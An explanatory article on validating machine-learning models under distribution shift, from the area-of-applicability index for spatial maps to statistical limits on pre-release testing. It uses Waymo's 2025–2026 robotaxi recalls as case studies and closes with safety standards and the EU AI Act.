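Users need to see the area where an accuracy score applies as well as the score itself. In *Navigating Challenges in Spatial Machine Learning* (2026), a post on the blog Thinking in spatial patterns about a paper by eleven researchers, Jakub Nowosad recommends masking places outside that area, or at least marking them clearly.

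### Weak points of the index

The 972 simulations were a favourable test of the index because the climate variables almost completely determined the answer, so an unfamiliar climate was the main possible source of error. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between the index and the error where the predictors explain less, as in Ploton's forests. The model may also happen to be right in a place with a high index.

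The index also depends on choices that don't affect the model. Replacing rainfall with its logarithm leaves a random forest's predictions essentially unchanged, because each tree splits the data only by whether a value is above or below a cut-off. But it changes the distances between places, which can move the boundary of the area. A single unusual training plot on a mountain can also bring a whole mountain range inside the area. Meyer, Milà and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting how many training points lie within the threshold distance of each place.

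More seriously, the index can't distinguish two places that match in every measured predictor but differ in an unmeasured one. Suppose two forests have the same climate, terrain and satellite colour, but loggers cut one of them decades ago, so it now holds 200 tonnes of biomass per hectare while the other holds 300. This is plausible. Ploton and colleagues note that common satellite sensors stop responding to biomass above about 100 tonnes per hectare, and the average in their data was 296.

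If every training plot is in unlogged forest, the model predicts 300 tonnes for both, and cross-validation finds no error. In a logged region the prediction is 100 tonnes too high, yet the index is 0, the best possible value. As with the wheat and barley fields, no method can detect this concept shift from the predictors alone.

Cross-validation estimates the error more accurately if the training plots include both kinds of forest. If half the plots are logged and the two kinds are mixed together, the model predicts 250 everywhere, and cross-validation correctly gives an error of about 50 tonnes. If the logged plots are all in one region and the unlogged plots are in another, random folds still give 50, but holding back a whole region gives 100. That overstates the error of the final model, which trains on both regions, but it does show that something unmeasured differs between them.

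Geographic distance can therefore serve as a warning even when the predictors look familiar. Linnenbrink and colleagues also note that different relationships may apply far from the training data, even where the measured predictors are the same. The simulation by Mahoney and colleagues had this problem, because the true values depended partly on a variable that the models never received. That may be one reason why the errors on new landscapes were so much larger than the estimates from random folds.

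### Deep networks and independent tests

The index needs an importance value for each predictor. This is easy to calculate for a random forest with 19 climate variables, but a deep network that reads images may have thousands of pixel values as inputs, and the importance of a single pixel means little. An alternative is to measure distances between embeddings. Meyer and Pebesma mention earlier work that did this, but they wanted a method that also works for other kinds of model.

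Ratsakatika and colleagues combined the two approaches. They calculated the index from TESSERA's 128 embedding numbers and six predictors for terrain and access, weighting each by its importance to a classifier made of decision trees. Following a later rule, they set the threshold at the largest index among the training points after excluding outliers. The area of applicability included 98.4% of the forest in their study area, 65% of the forest across the whole Carpathian range, and only 18% of Carpathian forest below 400 metres.

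These percentages show where the embeddings resemble the training data, and the researchers suggest using them to decide where to collect new labels. The team didn't test the map's accuracy outside the study area, so the percentages don't show that the map is right there. The classifier also wasn't a deep network, so the result doesn't show whether the index would work for a network fine-tuned end to end.

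Linnenbrink and colleagues tested the area of applicability in their repeat of the Amazon experiment. When they counted only the predictions inside it, the cross-validation error came closer to the true error. But Meyer worked on both that study and the original simulations, and both used random forest models. Ratsakatika's team could run an independent test by checking randomly chosen parcels of forest across the Carpathians, both inside and outside the area. If the method works, the error inside should match the cross-validation error. Equally large errors inside and outside would suggest that the index doesn't capture what makes old-growth forest hard to recognise.

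## What testing before release cannot show

A random sample of test places gives a fair estimate of a map's average error, but it takes far more data to show that a dangerous error almost never happens. This problem is severe for driverless taxis, which steer by cameras, radar, laser scanners and stored maps, because a single wrong output can kill someone. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs such taxis in 15 US cities. It has issued several recalls since late 2025, each covering thousands of vehicles. Its filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describe failures that testing before release had not prevented.

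### How many miles it takes

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible after n trials without a failure, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

A flood model that makes no serious mistake on 300 test scenes could therefore still make one in every 100.

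The same rule applies to miles driven. Road crashes in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car's rate of fatal crashes is below one per 100 million miles, the developer must drive it 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016).

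If one fatal crash occurs during the test, the required distance rises to 474 million miles. Even a car whose true rate of fatal crashes is half the target would usually fail the original test, because its chance of completing 300 million miles without a fatal crash is only exp(−1.5), or 22%.

The calculation also assumes that future miles will resemble past ones. Suppose the cars drove only 30,000 of the 300 million miles through road works. Those miles show only that the failure rate in road works is below one failure per 10,000 miles. If the cars then move to roads where road works make up 1% of the distance, the overall rate could be as high as one failure per million miles, which is 100 times the rate the test seemed to rule out.

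### Equal scores, different models

A test can also be too coarse to distinguish a good model from a bad one. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equal test scores but different behaviour in use. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting numbers. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs but over 2 points on pixelated ones. Their classifiers for eye disease also diverged on images from a camera type missing from the training data.

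Suppose every closed lane in the training and test data has both orange cones and a closure sign. One model learns to identify closures by the cones and another by the signs, and both find every closure in the test. When a road crew later puts out cones but no sign, a car using the second model drives into the closed lane.

Later work disagreed about how much this matters. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models and found that those more accurate on familiar data were usually more accurate on shifted data too. This pattern held for satellite images from later years but was much weaker for tumour slides from a new hospital. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found cases of the opposite pattern, in which the best models on familiar data were not the best after a shift.

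The results are compatible. If models range from 40% to 90% accuracy on familiar data, the ones at 90% will probably also do better under a shift. But this pattern doesn't help a developer choose between five candidates that all score 90%, the situation D'Amour and colleagues described. In a later example, the calibration rankings of the satellite encoders changed almost completely under cloud.

### Conditions nobody listed

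A developer can't write a test for a condition that nobody has thought of, but can estimate how often such conditions will turn up. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple formula for this in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (events seen so far)

If test drivers log 10,000 unusual events, and 50 kinds of event appear in the log exactly once, then about 50 / 10,000, or 0.5%, of the next unusual events will be of a kind not yet in the log. A fleet that meets 1,000 unusual events a day would see about five events of kinds not in the log each day. The formula doesn't predict which of them are dangerous, and like the mileage rule, it assumes that conditions stay the same.

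### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and issued its first freeway recall the following June, after its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. The recall covered 3,871 driving systems, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, which Waymo wrote and NHTSA published (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describe another recall, which Waymo filed in November.

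| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars in Phoenix drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, once on the first date and five times on the second |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software; freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
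| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files the second freeway recall, for 4,488 vehicles |

The public record doesn't establish whether distribution shift caused these failures. In the June filing, Waymo attributes them to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". A failure to recognise the zone would fit a covariate shift if the training data contained few freeway closures, but Waymo doesn't describe its training data. Wrong priorities are a design gap, which more training images of construction zones would not fix. Waymo could use its driving logs to tell the two causes apart. If the software correctly identified a closure and the car drove in anyway,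 the fault lies in how the software chose between hazards.

Either way, road works are common, and the Phoenix closures were planned in advance. In the first version of the filing, dated 17 June, Waymo promised improvements in general terms. The 2 July version describes software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority and slows the car when it may already be in one. The fix therefore addressed both suspected causes, but cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn.

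Outsiders can't calculate how often the cars fail at closures, because neither the June filing nor the reports about the November one give the number of closures that the cars handled correctly. Eight failures would be far more serious in 100 closures than in 100,000.

### School buses, floodwater and dark traffic lights

Waymo's other failures have clearer causes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. Its software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature caused this behaviour only after a 20 August 2025 software release changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that change, the system sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the bus and moved it.

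The old feature took its inputs from the prediction software, and those inputs had changed overnight, much as Sentinel-2's stored values did in January 2022. The buses had not changed, so this was not a distribution shift in the outside world. Waymo controlled both the feature and the prediction software, which makes the problem a design gap. The case also shows why miles driven before an update are weak evidence about the updated software.

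Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after that date. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating several, including two in Austin in January 2026. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in at least one case a remote worker in Michigan misidentified a school bus, which is a human error rather than a shift in inputs or a gap in the driving software. The causes of the other incidents have not been established. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026).

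The floodwater recall resulted from a design gap. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. A better detector of unfamiliar inputs would have made no difference, because the car had already detected the hazard.

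A similar gap appears in the second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), one of its cars followed a police officer's directions at a junction, then had a collision after something briefly hid the officer from view. A test in which the officer stays visible would not reveal the problem.

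When the power failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars already had a rule for dark traffic lights. Waymo explained in a blog post that they treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that answers came late, and stationary cars added to the traffic jams.

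Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every ten hours, and each answer takes a worker 30 seconds. One worker can answer 120 requests an hour, which is enough for the usual 100. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights and every car requests help once every ten minutes, there are 6,000 requests an hour, and the company needs 50 workers. This is a covariate shift, because a rare input has become common. Testing one car at one dark traffic light would not reveal the problem, because the flaw is in the company's plan for the whole fleet.

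### Waymo's safety record

Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents". A spokesperson quoted by Wilkins described the November recalls as standard steps in testing and refining the technology. According to Wilson, Waymo also argues that recall procedures don't suit software that a company keeps improving.

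Waymo's cars can have a low overall crash rate and still have a serious weakness around road works. The crash figures are averages over all the company's driving without a human at the wheel, and closed freeway lanes make up a tiny part of that. If the averages are right, replacing these cars with human drivers everywhere would cause more injuries. That is a good argument against banning the cars altogether, but the averages are little help in deciding whether the cars should drive past road crews on freeways at night.

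Waymo also reports that none of the eleven closed-lane events in the November recall led to a collision or injury. That is too few events to show that the risk is low. Even if they were independent, a collision risk of up to 24% per event would be consistent with that record, since at 24% the chance of no collisions in eleven events is about 5% (0.76¹¹). They probably weren't independent, because three happened on the same day.

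### Declaring where a system may operate

Developers can limit a car to certain types of road, speeds, weather and times of day, a set of conditions engineers call its *operational design domain*.

The fastest remedy is to restrict where and when a system operates. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places where fast roads were at high risk of flooding. It still had no finished software fix when it filed the recall more than two weeks later. In November it stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere, which keeps the cars out of closed freeway lanes.

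But the system, or someone supervising it, has to detect when conditions fall outside the domain. A rule against driving where floods are likely depends on weather forecasts, and AI weather models tend to underestimate very heavy rain. Restrictions also reduce the operator's business. Officials in Austin asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools when pupils arrive and leave, and Wilson reports that the company declined.

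A domain also contains more combinations of conditions than anyone can test. Ten conditions, such as light, rain and road type, with four levels each, give 4¹⁰ (about a million) combinations. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of levels, but they would still miss most failures that occur only when three conditions combine, such as rain at night beside a closed lane.

### Simulation and stress tests

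Simulation lets developers test rare conditions many times. Suppose a car meets a closed lane once every 10,000 freeway miles. If it handles all 1,000 closures in a simulation, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.3% per closure, or 3 failures per 10 million miles. The car would have to drive about 10 million miles to meet 1,000 real closures.

Simulation results depend on how closely the simulated road closures match real ones. If the simulated cones are brighter than real cones, or always stand in neat rows, the car may pass the simulation and fail on the road. Recordings of real drives are more realistic, but they stop being valid once the car being tested acts differently from the car that recorded them, because the other drivers in the recording can't react.

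Stress tests, which change one condition at a time, help with underspecification. A developer could remove the signs from simulated closures and see which models still stop, but would first have to suspect that signs matter. Waymo also tested its school-bus fix, and wrote in the recall report that installation began after "successful validation", but incidents continued afterwards. The incident with the remote worker suggests that a test of the car's software could not have covered some of them.

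### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer installs new software on a few vehicles first, then on more if nothing goes wrong. When Waymo expands, it runs closed-course trials and then phased tests on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

Releasing an update to a few cars first limits the harm from frequent faults, but rare faults usually go undetected. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars drives 450,000 miles a day, and a new release contains a fault that appears once per million miles. If 5% of the cars run the release for a week, they drive 157,500 miles and have a 15% chance of encountering the fault. Once every car has the release, the fault appears about every two days.

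The school-bus fault followed this pattern. Waymo's release dates from 20 August 2025 and reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident came on 22 September. The timing of a trial matters as well as its mileage, because a trial that runs only in July will encounter few school buses. Similarly, testing a flood model in summer doesn't show how it handles snow.

### Monitoring after release

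Waymo's own monitoring, not police or bus cameras, found the first school-bus incident. The company then took 56 days to get a fix into every car. An alarm for changed inputs would not have shortened that time, because the buses looked the same as before. Waymo had to notice that its cars were passing stopped buses more often, which required monitoring the cars' behavior as well as their inputs.

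Outside counts of failures depend on who is counting. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while an NHTSA email about Austin mentions 19 documented incidents of cars passing stopped buses. The company says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

A period without reported incidents after a fix is weak evidence too. Published accounts mention no freeway incidents between 25 June, when service resumed, and the end of September. If none occurred, those 98 days would be consistent with a rate of up to one incident every 33 days. There were eight incidents in the next 37 days. Waymo may have driven more freeway miles, met more road works or changed its software, or the November filing may cover only incidents from 1 October onwards.

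Before it lets the cars back on freeways, California now wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. By the rule of three, showing that the cars miss fewer than one closure in 1,000 would take 3,000 closures in a row without a mistake. Potter notes that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect some of this evidence without driverless trips.

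### What standards and laws require

The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but the design falls short, as in the floodwater case. It classes situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Developers have to reduce both known and unknown hazardous situations, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep looking for new hazards after release. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a structured argument that the product is safe, with measurements in use that would show if the argument is wrong. Both standards require the developer to state what evidence it is relying on in place of the missing 300 million miles.

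US federal law does not require companies to follow these standards. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts after a defect appears. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but it does not cover a car that drives through road works without hitting anything. California has more control because companies need a state permit to run driverless cars there, and the state used that power in November.

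The EU's AI Act (2024) sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires training and test data to reflect the place and setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose makes necessary. For example, a developer selling such a system in Finland would have to consider snow. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, but the Act doesn't define "appropriate" with a number. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, whether in the system or its surroundings. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on performance after release, and Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days.

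Developers don't have to meet these high-risk duties yet. The Act originally applied most of them from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that EU negotiators agreed on in 2026, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including safety components in road-traffic management and water supply. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

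Many models that process satellite images will never fall under these duties, since mapping last year's wheat harvest, for example, is not normally a high-risk use. Robotaxis are also mostly outside them, because the EU approves cars under separate vehicle rules. The Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it updates those rules. The 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles already requires manufacturers to report on safety in use.
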